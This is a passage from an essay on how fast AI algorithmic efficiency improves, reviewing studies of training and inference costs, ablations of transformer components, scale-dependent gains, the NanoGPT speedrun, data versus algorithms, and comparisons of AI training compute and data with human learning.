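Developers who are catching up know that the goal is achievable, and they can use a stronger model to write or select training data. The leaders lack these advantages. Epoch AI mentions DistilBERT, an early distilled model that kept 97% of the ability of its teacher, BERT, with 3% of the training compute, not counting the compute used to train BERT. Similarly, a small model might one day reach adult human competence with 10^24 FLOP of its own training, after its developers had used far more compute to train its teacher. Catch-up rates therefore measure how fast abilities spread to people with less hardware, but they overstate how fast the leading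 developers improve. For this reason, Ho and colleagues excluded distilled models from their benchmark study as far as public information allowed.

The lines also depend on very few models. Epoch AI notes that one of MIRI's capability levels implies a 30,000-fold yearly fall in the compute needed. In another case, OpenAI's GPT-5 matched Grok 4, a model from Elon Musk's xAI, about a month later with a fifth of the compute. At that rate, the yearly gain would be a factor of 5^12, or about 244 million. xAI had probably used more compute than it needed, since algorithms could not plausibly have improved that much. Taking the median reduces the influence of such cases, but a wasteful training run can still make the next efficient one look like algorithmic progress.

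*The Closing Window* (2026), which discusses how governments could keep control of advanced AI, gives a range of estimates for algorithmic progress from 3-fold to 60-fold yearly gains. The low end comes from a pre-training trend and the high end from a catch-up trend. The catch-up estimate is more relevant to a rule that limits who can train a dangerous model.

### The cost of running a model

Inference efficiency can improve without any change in how much compute a model takes to train. A developer can even trade one for the other, by training a small model for longer than usual so that it is cheap to run afterwards. Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues (2025), in *The Price of Progress*, measured inference through prices. For each benchmark they calculated what it cost to run a model through the whole test, and fitted

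ln(price) = β₀ + β₁ × logit(score) + β₂ × t

where t is time and β₂ gives the rate at which prices fall for a constant score. The logit is a transformation that stretches the scale near 0% and 100%, where each extra point is harder to gain. Using the price of the whole test matters because reasoning models often charge little per token but produce a great many tokens. On GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions, the researchers had 138 prices for 93 models from April 2024 onwards.

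Prices fell 5-fold to 10-fold a year, partly because hardware got cheaper and partly because companies cut their profit margins. To reduce the effect of changing margins, the researchers looked separately at open-weight models. Any company can download and sell access to these, so competition should keep their prices close to cost. After the researchers also divided out the fall in hardware prices, a decline of about threefold a year remained. Across all models, prices fell 31-fold a year in the highest band of GPQA Diamond scores and only 1.7-fold in the lowest.

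An efficiency gain of threefold a year is close to the 2024 estimate for pre-training and to a well-known guess by Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* gives halving times of 8 months for the 2024 estimate, 6 months for Amodei's guess and 7½ months for the threefold estimate. The agreement is weaker confirmation than it appears, because one study measured training and the other measured the cost of use.

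### Amodei's multipliers and the estimates of 2026

In January 2025, Amodei guessed that the gain was "maybe ~4x/year". He wrote that laboratories often find small improvements, which he calls compute multipliers, of about 1.2x, sometimes medium ones of about 2x, and occasionally very large ones of about 10x. Four small multipliers and one medium one come to 1.2^4 × 2 ≈ 4.1, so a year without a very large one could match his estimate. Amodei can see unpublished results at a leading laboratory, but he offered no data, and his figures are round numbers.

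His account falls between the extremes in the dispute. Gains vary widely in size, but the largest kind he mentions would equal only 20 months of progress at a fourfold yearly rate.

Anson Ho, the first author of both the language-model study and the benchmark study, reviewed the evidence for Epoch AI in February 2026. His best guess was a tenfold gain a year for all training, including post-training, with an 80% interval of 2-fold to 50-fold. This is higher than most of the estimates he reviewed, partly because those studies capture post-training so incompletely. He considered the individual studies poor but thought it unlikely that different methods would all yield several-fold gains by coincidence. He also noted that OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b, released in 2025, took about the same compute to train as GPT-3 had in 2020 but did much better on MMLU, a test of general knowledge. He derived a gain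 of 2-fold to 5-fold a year from this and other OpenAI models that don't use long reasoning.

| Source | What gets cheaper | Yearly factor | Range |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ho and colleagues (2024) | Pre-training to a fixed loss | 2.7 | 1.8–6.4 (95% interval) |
| Ho and colleagues (2025) | Training to a fixed capability | 6 | 1–50 (across model families) |
| Epoch AI (Anson Ho's guess) | All training, including post-training | 10 | 2–50 (80% interval) |
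| MIRI | Matching an existing model | 16–60 | 2–200 (80% interval around a guess of 20) |
| Gundlach and colleagues | Running a model at a fixed score | 3 | 1.5–6.8 (90% interval) |

In *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, Tadepalli (2026) combined four earlier estimates in October and got gains of about 2.5-fold a year, with a range of 1.5 to 7.5. This more recent figure is lower than Ho's guess, but it uses no new measurements. It mixes inference prices with training studies, and one of the four estimates counts only the gains that don't grow with scale.

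There are also signs that AI has been advancing faster since these data were collected. METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, had unusual access to Anthropic for its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). According to Mowshowitz's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (2026), METR found capabilities advancing about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, with a range of 1.3 to 3 times. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative. The estimate also measures capabilities, which improve with more hardware as well as better software, so it doesn't justify simply doubling any of the numbers in the table.

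### What could bias the estimates

All these training studies measure efficiency as a residual, the improvement not explained by growth in compute. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) compares this to the way economists measure productivity, as the growth in output not due to extra labour and capital. The estimate therefore includes any errors elsewhere in the calculation, the benefits of better data, and gains that appear only because the models grew larger.

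Whitfill (2025), in *Note on Selection Bias in Observational Estimates of Algorithmic Progress*, points out that the 2024 language study's equation treats all laboratories as having equally good algorithms at any given time. Some are ahead, and laboratories choose how much data and compute to use partly based on how good their algorithms are. If the laboratories with the best algorithms use less data because they need less to beat their rivals, models trained on small datasets will look surprisingly good. The fit will then underestimate the value of data and overestimate how much of the improvement came from the passage of time. If the best laboratories instead collect the most data, the error goes the other way, because some of the benefit of their algorithms will look like a benefit of data.

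Whitfill had some evidence that the study had overestimated progress. In experiments that keep the algorithm fixed, β, the exponent for data in the scaling law, is about 0.37, whereas Ho and colleagues' fit gave about 0.04. The estimated exponential growth rate has β in its denominator, so a first correction would divide the rate by nine. Applied to the whole trend, this would reduce the yearly gain from 2.7-fold to 1.1-fold.

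Whitfill did not treat this as a corrected estimate, since the two values of β could differ for many other reasons. Ho and colleagues attributed the gap to the scale of the models in their dataset. In Whitfill's simulations, a true growth rate of 45% a year was estimated as 93% when better algorithms tended to be used with smaller datasets (a correlation of −0.5), and as 16.5% when they tended to be used with larger ones (+0.5). The criticism makes the 2024 figure less certain but does not show that it is too high. Anson Ho accepted that the criticism might be devastating. The benchmark study partly avoids the problem by estimating the effect of compute within families of models that share a recipe, but that estimate uses only twelve models, all from one company.

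Developers also train models specifically to do well on the kinds of questions that benchmarks contain. This raises scores for the same compute, so it looks like greater efficiency even if the model is no more useful. *Recent and forecasted rates of software and hardware* puts the yearly gain at about 2.5-fold to 3.5-fold for text prediction, MMLU and GPQA, and at more than tenfold for mathematics and coding. Targeted training could explain some of that difference. But progress in mathematics and coding may really have been faster, because computers can check the answers, which makes reinforcement learning easier. Ho thinks benchmarks exaggerate progress only slightly, because models carry over part of what they learn to other work.

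Choosing newer tests brings a related problem. Many tasks in MIRI's index require a model to use software tools over several steps. Hardly anyone trained models for this in 2023, so the index understates how good that year's models were at the jobs people gave them.

Post-training is the largest gap in the data. Companies rarely publish how much compute they spend on it, and most datasets count only pre-training. This makes models with a lot of reasoning training look more efficient than they are. Reasoning models also use more compute per answer, which offsets part of the apparent saving in training. The 2024 study instead underestimates efficiency gains, because it excludes improvements from post-training methods.

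The few available figures suggest that post-training improvements are large. Epoch AI lists gains of usually 5-fold to 30-fold for single post-training techniques, and roughly 10-fold from early reasoning models on science and mathematics tests. Anthropic has informally suggested threefold a year for post-training as a whole, without giving its reasons. If a single technique can give a 30-fold gain, the biggest individual steps in the field may come from post-training, where the data are worst.

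### Why a yearly average cannot settle the dispute

In the example of the twenty innovations, efficiency rises 1,024-fold in a decade, or twofold a year on average, whether the gain comes in equal steps or all at once.

Fitting a line to the data may not distinguish the two cases either. Suppose a researcher fits a straight line to the logarithm of efficiency, using evenly spaced observations. If the whole gain comes in a single step, a fraction p of the way through the period, the fitted slope is 6p(1 − p) times the true average. When the step comes about two years into the decade (p = 0.21), this factor is 1, so the slope is the same as ten yearly doublings would give. When the step comes in the middle, the slope is 50% too steep.

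Data on algorithmic efficiency are widely scattered around the trend line because laboratories adopt a method at different times and estimates of their compute are often rough. This noise could easily hide a sudden tenfold gain, though a 1,000-fold gain at the frontier would be hard to miss.

The equation in the 2024 study assumes that efficiency grows exponentially, so fitting it produces one smooth rate even if progress came in steps. Ho and colleagues also tried versions in which the scaling exponents changed over time, and these predicted the data almost as well. Because the data hardly favor one equation over another, they are a poor guide to whether progress came from many small advances or a few large ones.

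The benchmark study is more useful here because it estimates each model's capability without assuming anything about time. Greenblatt's example of a large jump is a 400-fold efficiency gain. With k at 0.168, that gain would add 0.168 × ln 400 ≈ 1.0 to the capability of a model trained with the same compute. The original GPT-4 scores 1.60 on this scale and GPT-5 scores 2.65, so a jump of that size would have produced in a few months nearly all the progress between them, which took almost two and a half years.

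Nothing like that happened in the period the study covers. One of the sharpest rises came with reasoning training in 2024. Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet scored 1.81 in June, and OpenAI's o1-mini scored 2.16 in September. If the two took similar compute to train, the difference corresponds to an efficiency gain of about eightfold, though k was estimated from models without reasoning training and may not apply well to o1-mini. Ho and colleagues tested the whole series for a change of pace and found that capabilities grew 1.95 times as fast after April 2024 as before. But their test also detected an acceleration in 38% of artificial datasets that contained none. Even if the acceleration was real, a forecaster who extended the old trend in September 2024 would have only slightly underestimated the following year's capabilities.

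The yearly rate helps determine what should count as a jump. A 400-fold gain equals six years of progress in training efficiency at 2.7-fold a year, but only 2.6 years at tenfold a year. If the higher estimates are right, a discovery has to be larger to stand out from ordinary progress, and Amodei's rare tenfold multiplier equals only about one year of it.

The record is therefore evidence against language models having already advanced by jumps of several hundredfold. It is much less informative about the method Byrnes expects, because these datasets contain mostly the best published models of their time, and that method would probably not appear in them until it overtook language models. Until then, Byrnes's view implies the same smooth trend as Greenblatt's.

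## Experiments that break the gains into their causes

A trend line shows the total gain in efficiency but not which innovations caused it. To identify them, researchers can train models with and without a particular innovation and compare how much compute each needs. Removing a single component from a working system for this purpose is called an ablation. In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025) used ablations and larger comparisons to look for the sources of the 22,000-fold gain in pre-training efficiency that the 2024 language-model study implies for 2012 to 2023. They could reconstruct a 3,360-fold gain, most of which came from two changes whose benefits grew with the size of the training run.

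### Taking a modern model apart

The ablations used a small transformer of 3.6 million weights with today's standard components. The researchers swapped individual components for older ones and measured how much compute each version needed to reach the same loss on web text.

| Component | What it does | Newer and older choice | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Normalisation | Keeps signals within a steady range | Before each layer, instead of after it | 1.87 |
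| Optimiser | Decides how to adjust the weights | AdamW, instead of plain gradient descent | 1.67 |
| Position encoding | Tells the network the order of the tokens | Rotary, instead of sinusoidal | 1.44 |
| Activation function | Turns a unit's input into its output | SwiGLU, instead of GeLU | 1.17 |
| Learning-rate schedule | Changes the size of the adjustments during training | Several common schedules | under 1.05 |

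No single change doubled efficiency, and the changes together achieved less than their separate figures suggest. When the researchers compared the modern transformer with the kind of network that preceded it, they measured a 7.9-fold improvement, whereas multiplying the individual gains gives 21.7-fold. Undoing four of the newer components at once reduced efficiency by a factor of only 1.33, compared with the 3.55 predicted from the separate ablations. The 1.33 figure is fragile, because it becomes 2.7 if one compares individual training runs instead of fitted curves.

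Gundlach and colleagues give the analogy of putting a Model T engine into a modern car. The engine would probably perform worse than in the Model T, so the experiment would exaggerate how much engines have improved. The components of a modern transformer are likewise suited to one another, so removing one reduces the benefit of the others.

If the twenty innovations in the earlier example were all useless without each other, removing any one would destroy the whole 1,024-fold gain, so each would appear in an ablation to account for the full gain. The parts of the small transformer depend on each other in a similar but milder way, and the gain from the whole set is far too small for its completion to count as a jump.

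### Two changes that mattered more at larger scale

Before 2017, the leading language models were mostly long short-term memory networks, or LSTMs. An LSTM processes text one token at a time and keeps information about earlier tokens in a fixed-size memory. A transformer can use information from every earlier token in a passage directly, and during training it can process all the passage's tokens at once.

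Gundlach and colleagues trained both kinds of network at a range of sizes, up to 29 million weights for the transformers and 20.5 million for the LSTMs. They then fitted a scaling law to each:

L − 1.9 = A × C^(−α)

L is the loss, C is the training compute and A is a constant. The 1.9 is an estimate of the loss that no amount of compute could remove. The exponent α, which measures how quickly extra compute reduces the rest, was 0.093 for the modern transformer and 0.067 for the LSTM, so the transformer's advantage grows with scale. The LSTM needed 7.9 times as much compute as the transformer to reach a loss of 5.3, and 29 times as much to reach 4.4.

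The two exponents also determine how fast the gain grows with compute. Since 0.093 / 0.067 − 1 ≈ 0.39, the gain is roughly proportional to the transformer's compute to the power 0.4. A transformer needs about 27 times as much compute to reach a loss of 4.4 as to reach 5.3, and 27^0.4 ≈ 3.7, which matches the increase in the gain from 7.9 to 29. A transformer with the four older components had an exponent of 0.089, so the improvements since 2017 barely changed the exponent.

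The other scale-dependent change was a correction to how developers divide compute between a larger model and more data. In 2020 Jared Kaplan and colleagues at OpenAI recommended spending most of any increase on model size. With 100 times more compute, a developer who followed their formula would make the model about 29 times larger but use only 3.5 times more data. In 2022 DeepMind researchers found that size and data should grow about equally, so each should rise roughly tenfold for the same increase in compute, and they trained a model called Chinchilla to test this. Kaplan's team went wrong partly because it experimented with small models and didn't count all of their weights.

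This correction made almost no difference around 10^20 FLOP, where the two recipes perform about equally well. Above that scale, the older recipe wastes a growing share of the compute. Byrnes suggests in *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* that the mistake lasted until 2022 because it wasted little compute until training runs became very large, and because finding it required a series of expensive runs.

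Gundlach and colleagues extended both curves to 1.3 × 10^22 FLOP, their figure for the compute of a notable model in 2023. Because gains multiply, it is easier to compare their contributions by counting doublings:

| Change | Gain | Doublings | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| LSTM to transformer, trained by Kaplan's recipe | 352 | 8.5 | 72% |
| Kaplan's recipe to Chinchilla's | 3.7 | 1.9 | 16% |
| Everything else they counted | 2.6 | 1.4 | 12% |
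| Total | about 3,360 | 11.7 | 100% |

The two scale-dependent changes account for 88% of the doublings. Most of the remainder is a factor of 2 for mixture-of-experts models, which use only part of the network for each token. Gundlach and colleagues took that figure from other studies. They originally put the total at 6,930 but lowered it in a revised analysis. 22,000 is still about 6.5 times the revised total. Better data, better ways of splitting text into tokens or many small innovations could explain the difference, and so could an error in the exponents.

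### How an old discovery can look like new progress

If a gain grows with compute, it can keep rising for years after researchers have stopped inventing anything. Gundlach and colleagues cite an estimate that the training compute of notable models grew 4.1-fold a year. With the gain proportional to compute to the power 0.4, that gives

4.1^0.4 ≈ 1.8

so the measured efficiency of transformers, compared with LSTMs, rises about 1.8-fold a year with no new algorithm at all. Over six years this comes to a factor of about 30. The paper's own figure for this comparison is slightly lower, at 1.63-fold a year.

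The measured rate of algorithmic progress therefore depends heavily on the baseline. If developers train ever larger mixture-of-experts transformers and change nothing else, their algorithms improve by 63% a year relative to LSTMs, but not at all relative to ordinary transformers, over which they have a constant twofold advantage.

It is less certain that this effect explains the published trends. A reader of Byrnes's essay pointed out that the 2024 study includes many models from after 2018, trained at different times and with different amounts of compute. If a later model were no better than an earlier one with the same compute, the statistical fit should show no progress. But the same reader acknowledged that later models also tended to use more compute. This makes the effects of time and compute hard to separate. Scale-dependence probably inflates the older estimates of yearly progress,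 but nobody has established by how much.

### How far to trust the extrapolation

The figure of 3,360 depends on extrapolating far beyond the data. The largest LSTM had 20.5 million weights and trained on about 40 tokens per weight. The usual formula, 6 × weights × tokens, puts its training compute at roughly 10^17 FLOP. The final experiments took three days on eight V100s, which are 2017 accelerators. The reconstruction applies the result at 1.3 × 10^22 FLOP, about five orders of magnitude more compute than the largest LSTM used.

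Over such a distance, a small error in the slope produces a very large error in the estimated gain. When the researchers held the measured loss at 10^16 FLOP fixed and changed the gap between the two exponents by 25% up or down, the total gain ranged from 485 to 35,860. The two scale-dependent changes accounted for most of the gain throughout this range. So the finding that a few changes dominate is more certain than any estimate of how much they contributed.

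Poor tuning could also have affected the comparison. Developers have spent years learning how to scale transformers, while hardly anyone has studied how to scale LSTMs, so a better training recipe might improve the LSTM's slope. The researchers cite a similar case, in which people long believed that plain gradient descent was much worse than newer optimisers for transformers, until a recent study nearly closed the gap by choosing better settings.

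An earlier study reached a similar conclusion by a rougher method. Josephson, Jack Sanderson and others tested several innovations on a GPT-2-style model with about 165 million weights. Three that help at any scale gave a combined gain of about 3.5-fold. For the transformer itself, the team relied on published estimates of a 10-fold to 50-fold gain at large scale. The team classified innovations partly by whether they appeared only in large models and did not test each one at several scales, so the study's evidence for scale-dependence is indirect.

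The gain from mixture-of-experts models may also depend on scale. Forethought's *Notes on Implications of Scale-Dependent Algorithms* cites one study that estimates a 7-fold gain at 10^22 FLOP and another that estimates a 20-fold gain at 10^20, with the gain increasing with compute in both. The estimates differ widely, but if either is right, Gundlach and colleagues' constant factor of 2 is too low. Forethought also suspects that reasoning training is scale-dependent, because reinforcement learning can only reward a correct solution if the model sometimes finds one. Nobody has measured how the gain from reasoning training changes with compute.

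### What public training records show

Progress on small models is much better documented, because hobbyists and researchers compete in public to train them quickly. The best-known contest is the NanoGPT speedrun. Entrants train a language model of about 124 million weights, the size of the smallest GPT-2, to a fixed loss on eight H100s as fast as they can. METR (2026) counted 77 records by 36 contributors between May 2024 and March 2026. Training time fell from 45 minutes to 1.43 minutes over that period, a 31-fold improvement.

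That is an average of between 4% and 5% per record, which is about as close to steady accumulation as a real case is likely to get. METR sorted the records by how original their ideas were. Fairly routine changes, such as adopting a new software library or adjusting settings, produced about a 21-fold gain, which leaves a factor of about 1.5 for deeper ideas. The only idea METR called a breakthrough was Muon, an optimiser that came out of the contest and that developers later used in large models such as Kimi K2.

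Much of the contest's progress, which ran at more than sixfold a year, was catching up. Techniques that entrants took directly from existing papers or libraries account for a factor of 6.7. The contest began in 2024 with a copy of GPT-2, which dates from 2019. In *Measuring the Dark Energy of AI Progress*, Gundlach therefore spreads the improvement over the years since GPT-2 and gets about 1.6-fold a year with the data held constant. The same techniques produced similar, though slightly smaller, gains in a model with 1.5 billion weights, and none looked strongly scale-dependent.

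Further gains have been small. Prime Intellect's *Autonomous AI research for nanogpt speedrun* (2026) describes two weeks in which AI agents made about 10,000 training runs on the contest's optimiser track, where the aim is to reach the target in fewer training steps. Their best result was 2,930 steps, 2% fewer than the human record of 2,990. Wang (2026) reports that in June another automated system cut the main record by 3%, from 79.7 to 77.34 seconds. METR (2026) later estimated that each further 1% improvement takes very roughly $2,500 of human labour.

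Andrej Karpathy, a co-founder of OpenAI, maintains nanochat, a project for training small chatbots cheaply. In January 2026 he wrote, in a note that Willison (2026) reproduces, that a nanochat model could beat the original GPT-2 on a set of knowledge and reasoning tests after about three hours of training. The training cost $73, whereas OpenAI had spent about $43,000 to train GPT-2 in 2019. The cost had fallen about 600-fold in seven years, or 2.5-fold a year. *Karpathy's Autoresearch* (Bansal, 2026) reports that the training time was down to about two hours by March.

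Byrnes used the 600-fold figure to check his own view of where progress comes from. He suggested this breakdown:

6 (cheaper hardware) × 5 (learning algorithms) × 2.5 (optimisation) × 8 (better data) = 600

Optimisation here means getting more out of particular chips, for example by moving data less. Excluding the gain from cheaper hardware, the total is 100-fold, or 1.9-fold a year. Improvements to the learning algorithm alone come to only 1.26-fold a year.

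Byrnes chose the factors to show that his account was possible and didn't measure them separately. Gundlach's analysis of an earlier GPT-2 replication supports part of the breakdown. After allowing for cheaper hardware and fewer operations, it leaves a factor of about 2.25 for better use of the chips. But Gundlach thinks better data, in the same amount, would give a factor of only 2 to 4. If that is right, algorithms and training methods contributed more than Byrnes allows.

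### Better data or better algorithms

Beren Millidge, an AI researcher, argued in *Most Algorithmic Progress is Data Progress* (2025) that what forecasters call algorithmic progress is mostly better data. Alibaba's Qwen3 has almost the same architecture and training setup as Meta's much older Llama 2, yet performs far better. Llama 2 was trained mostly on ordinary web pages, whereas Qwen3's training data included large amounts of mathematics, code and questions aimed at the skills that developers test. Millidge also cited AI developers' spending on data, noting that two suppliers, Scale AI and Surge AI, each had revenue of around $1 billion.

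Millidge admitted to offering no detailed evidence and proposed a direct test, which was to train an old and a new model recipe on both old and new data with the same compute. Patel and Han (2026) ran essentially this test in *Pretraining progress is mostly data*. They took one published model recipe and one public text dataset for each year from 2019 to 2025, trained combinations of them with up to 10^19 FLOP, and compared the results on ten fairly easy benchmarks. Replacing the 2019 data with the 2025 data gave a 12-fold gain, while replacing the model recipe gave a 3.7-fold gain.

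These gains overlap as well. Multiplying them would give a 44-fold improvement, but Patel and Han measured a joint gain of about 15-fold over six years, or 1.57-fold a year. That rate is much slower than the older estimates of nearly threefold a year. The experiments were too small to capture most of any scale-dependent gain, and they excluded synthetic data and expert-written material.

The balance may differ in frontier models. Patel and Han explain that a small model has little capacity, so it benefits from carefully selected text, while a large model may do better with more text of lower quality. They also think the main value of better model recipes was to make large training runs possible. Many innovations stop training from becoming unstable or running out of memory, a benefit that their measure of efficiency hardly captures.

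Distillation blurs the distinction further, because it trains one model on the output of another. Byrnes thinks distillation explains most of the threefold yearly fall in the cost of running a model. One reader objected that distillation should help only once, when developers first adopt it. Byrnes replied that teacher models keep improving, and that with a better teacher, a student with 40 billion weights might match performance that used to require 100 billion.

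Millidge saw the dependence on data as a reason to expect human-level AI later. If developers have to pay experts to demonstrate one skill after another, their models probably still lack the core learning ability that general intelligence would need. This agrees with Byrnes's premise that something important is missing. It also makes the history of language models a weaker precedent for gradual algorithmic progress, because years of buying and filtering data are poor evidence of how quickly a better learning algorithm would mature.

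### How much the core algorithm has improved

In February 2026, Byrnes estimated that the core learning algorithm had become less than 10 times more efficient since the transformer, excluding the Chinchilla correction. He allowed a factor of 3 for mixture-of-experts models, 1.5 for the smaller components that Gundlach and colleagues studied, and 2 for newer techniques that they didn't. These multiply to 9, or about 30% a year. He did not estimate the gain from methods that let models handle long texts, though he considers them important.

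Byrnes suspects that Amodei's guess of fourfold progress a year counts some gains twice. Suppose a company's chips run at 60% of their maximum speed. The company buys more chips, coordination problems reduce the speed to 40%, and its engineers restore it to 60%. This is a 1.5-fold improvement, but anyone who counts it separately and also counts the new chips as running at 60% has counted it twice. Such work can't produce exponential gains indefinitely, because no chip can exceed 100% of its maximum speed.

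In the first version of the essay, Byrnes put the figure at only 3 to 5. One reader disputed this, listing more than a dozen techniques from recent Chinese models that Gundlach and colleagues had not tested, and estimating that Muon alone doubled efficiency. The reader also pointed out that Gopher, a DeepMind model from 2021, matched two model families from 2023 on a common-sense test with about a tenth of the compute. Byrnes answered that Gopher had trained on far more books, so its advantage might come from data. But Byrnes, who says he has never trained a language model, added some of the techniques to his account and raised his estimate to 10. The estimate could well rise again, though it would have to rise a great deal to match the published trends.

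Anson Ho partly agrees. In Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress*, he notes that tenfold gains every year would make DeepSeek-V3 a million times more efficient than GPT-2, which came out almost six years earlier. The two models' algorithms don't look different enough to explain that. He thinks better data and the way gains depend on scale both matter, and that most existing estimates were therefore misleading.

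But Ho doesn't think the case is settled. Some studies tried to exclude distilled models and still found very rapid progress. Models also improved in the year before he wrote, even though training compute grew little. Ho thinks improved data probably explains this better than scale-dependent innovations do, though the two can overlap, since the benefit of improved data may itself depend on scale. He kept his estimate of tenfold a year for all software progress, including data and post-training. Byrnes's figure covers neither, so the two estimates conflict less than they seem to.

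### What a few large, scale-dependent gains mean for a jump

These experiments make a jump more plausible in one respect, because the history of language models looks more like the uneven case in the example of twenty innovations, with one very large gain among many small ones, than like the equal case. Gundlach and colleagues estimate that the transformer was already 77 times more efficient than an LSTM at the training scale of 2017, which equals almost six years of progress at their average rate of 2.1-fold a year. Developers at the time probably experienced a smaller step, because the comparison used a plain LSTM of a kind available in 2012 and left out later variants.

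A scale-dependent discovery also has a larger immediate effect if it comes late. If nobody had thought of the transformer until 2023, the first company to try one at full scale would have gained a factor of several hundred at once, instead of 77. Training runs have grown since then, so if LSTMs were still the best available method, replacing them now would bring an even larger gain.

But larger training runs make such a discovery harder to miss. Forethought argues that even a badly built transformer would now beat an LSTM by so much that somebody would notice. The transformer's advantage was already nearly eightfold in very small experiments, at around 10^15 FLOP, which a modern accelerator can perform in seconds. If the next important method behaves like this, companies have good reason to adopt it early, as Christiano expects.

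The harder case is a method that performs worse than existing ones in small experiments but better in large ones, a possibility that Gundlach and colleagues raise. Only an organisation willing to use a lot of compute on an unpromising idea would discover such a method. Josephson notes Tom Davidson's counterargument that researchers can extrapolate from smaller tests, but replies that a "small" test at a leading laboratory may now use hundreds of H100s. Either way, the discovery would probably happen inside a well-equipped company, and its full benefit would go to whoever had the largest clusters. That fits Greenblatt's picture of an approach through big data centres much better than Byrnes's picture of a small team with a few chips.

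Scale-dependence is less reassuring about a method that learns as efficiently as the brain. Such a method would show its full advantage at about 10^24 FLOP, which leading companies had passed by 2023, so it would not need larger clusters. Any earlier version that worked but was much less efficient would still need them.

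## Comparisons with human learning and the time needed to close the gap

If efficiency keeps improving at a steady rate, the time until AI matches the brain depends on the size of the remaining gap. Estimates of the gap range from none to a factor of about a million, depending on whether one compares compute or data, and on what counts as data.

### The gap in compute

AI companies usually keep their training compute secret, but in December 2026 Anthropic disclosed that most of the Claude models it had released that year used less than 10^26 FLOP, including some that set new performance records, according to Radar Digital's *Anthropic compares Claude training with OpenAI's* (2026). The forum user backslashN noted in *backslashN's Shortform* (2026) that the figure covers both pre-training and post-training, and that many of the models used considerably less. At 10^24 FLOP per human lifetime,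 each model below 10^26 FLOP used fewer than 100 lifetimes of compute.

The largest models probably used more. The biggest training run known to Epoch AI, for xAI's Grok 4, used about 5 × 10^26 FLOP, or 500 lifetimes. In *Model size scaling in 2023–2031*, Vladimir Nesov, who infers the size of models from hardware and prices, estimated 1.3 × 10^27 FLOP for the largest pre-training run of 2026. In the discussion under backslashN's post, Nesov considered dividing a similar estimate for Anthropic's Opus 4 models by four, so his 2026 figure may also be too high. The best models of late 2026 therefore probably used between several dozen and about 1,000 lifetimes of compute.

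Uncertainty about how much compute the brain uses matters more than these differences between models. Carlsmith's main range of 10^13 to 10^17 FLOP/s puts a lifetime between 10^22 and 10^26 FLOP. A model trained with 10^26 FLOP has therefore used 10,000 times as much compute as a person if the low end is right, and the same amount if the high end is right.

Even a ratio of 1 would not mean equal competence, because it compares only the compute that went into each learner. GPT-3 used about a third of a lifetime's compute in 2020, yet it could do few jobs unsupervised. The efficiency gap is the compute an AI needs to reach adult competence, divided by the compute a person needs. If a model has used 100 lifetimes of compute and still can't do something an ordinary adult can, the gap for that skill is more than 100, and nobody can say how much more until a model succeeds. The comparison can also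 make models look less efficient than they are, because some of their training compute goes towards a breadth of knowledge that no adult has. *Human-like Neural Nets by Catapulting*, an essay by the writer Gwern, points out that even a weak language model of 2024 knew about far more subjects than any one person.

### The gap in data

The human advantage looks much larger in data. In *The data black hole at the center of AI*, the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel (2026) assumes that a person hears and reads about 2,000 words an hour. Over 18 years of 16-hour days, this comes to about 200 million tokens. Frontier models train on tens to hundreds of trillions of tokens, which Patel describes as close to a million-fold difference. At the low end, 10 trillion tokens is 50,000 times as many as a person gets.

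Estimates of how many words a person takes in depend heavily on the assumptions. Patel calculated that GPT-3's 300 billion tokens amount to 1,500 childhoods. Cotra calculated only 100 lifetimes, based on someone who reads without a break and so takes in far more words than people normally do.

People also learn from what they see, hear and touch. Including this, Patel puts the total by adulthood at tens to hundreds of billions of tokens, so models use roughly 1,000 times as much. A calculation based on nerve signals gives the opposite result, with children receiving more information than models. The eyes send the brain about 1.2 × 10^7 bits of distinct information per second, or 2.4 × 10^15 bits over the roughly 200 million seconds a child is awake before age 12. A text collection of 40 trillion tokens, about the largest that developers of open models have reported, contains about 1.6 × 10^14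 bits if each token carries 4 bits of real information.

| What counts as data | Person | Model | Model's data relative to the person's |
|---|---|---|---|
| Words heard and read by adulthood | 2 × 10^8 tokens | 10^13 to 10^14 tokens or more | 50,000 to about 1,000,000 times |
| Words and all the senses, by adulthood | 10^10 to 10^11 tokens | 10^13 to 10^14 tokens or more | about 1,000 times |
| Visual information up to the age of 12 | 2.4 × 10^15 bits | 1.6 × 10^14 bits | one fifteenth |

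The last row is the least informative. Most of what reaches the eyes is repetitive, and Gwern's essay gives the example of someone sitting in a room looking at a computer screen. Byrnes estimates that more than 99% of the sensory data reaching the brain is visual, but says that people born blind, or both deaf and blind, are basically as intelligent and competent as anyone else except where the missing sense is directly relevant. They would be far behind if general intelligence came from the volume of sensory data. Patel makes the same point about deaf people who communicate only by signing and reading, and so take in far fewer than 200 million tokens of language. Byrnes also notes that a fair count would have to include the pictures used to train models.

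This is good evidence that the amount of sensory data matters little, but the kind of experience could still matter. A deafblind child can push something and feel it move, while a language model has to work out what pushing means from text. Children can also choose what to explore, but Gwern doubts this explains much, since they often explore almost at random and will watch the same video hundreds of times.

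### How much people know before they start

Many comparisons set an adult against a network that starts from random weights. An adult trying an unfamiliar video game already expects ladders to be for climbing, spikes to be dangerous and keys to open doors. To measure how much this knowledge helps, Dubey and colleagues (2018) made versions of a simple platform game that removed different clues. In one version, plain blocks replaced the recognisable objects. In another, background textures hid which surfaces and ladders a player could use. A third turned the game on its side so that gravity pulled sideways.

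Some of these changes slowed people substantially even on their own. When the researchers hid all the main visual clues about objects at the same time, the time people took to finish rose from under 2 minutes to over 20. Many players said they had resorted to memorising moves. Hiding the objects' identities made little difference to a reinforcement-learning agent in a smaller, related game, because the agent had no prior knowledge about objects.

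Prior knowledge therefore made people at least ten times faster at this game. The full advantage is probably larger, because even in the hardest version players could still use their understanding of space and of cause and effect. But the experiment does little to explain why AI models train on so much more data than a child receives. The players learned about ladders and keys in childhood, and that comparison already counts childhood learning.

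Evolution may have supplied some knowledge before learning begins. Patel replies that the genome is far too small to hold the equivalent of a trained network, since a frontier model's weights take up terabytes. The genome could still specify a good starting structure for the brain, or drives such as curiosity. These take little space to describe and could save a learner a lot of time.

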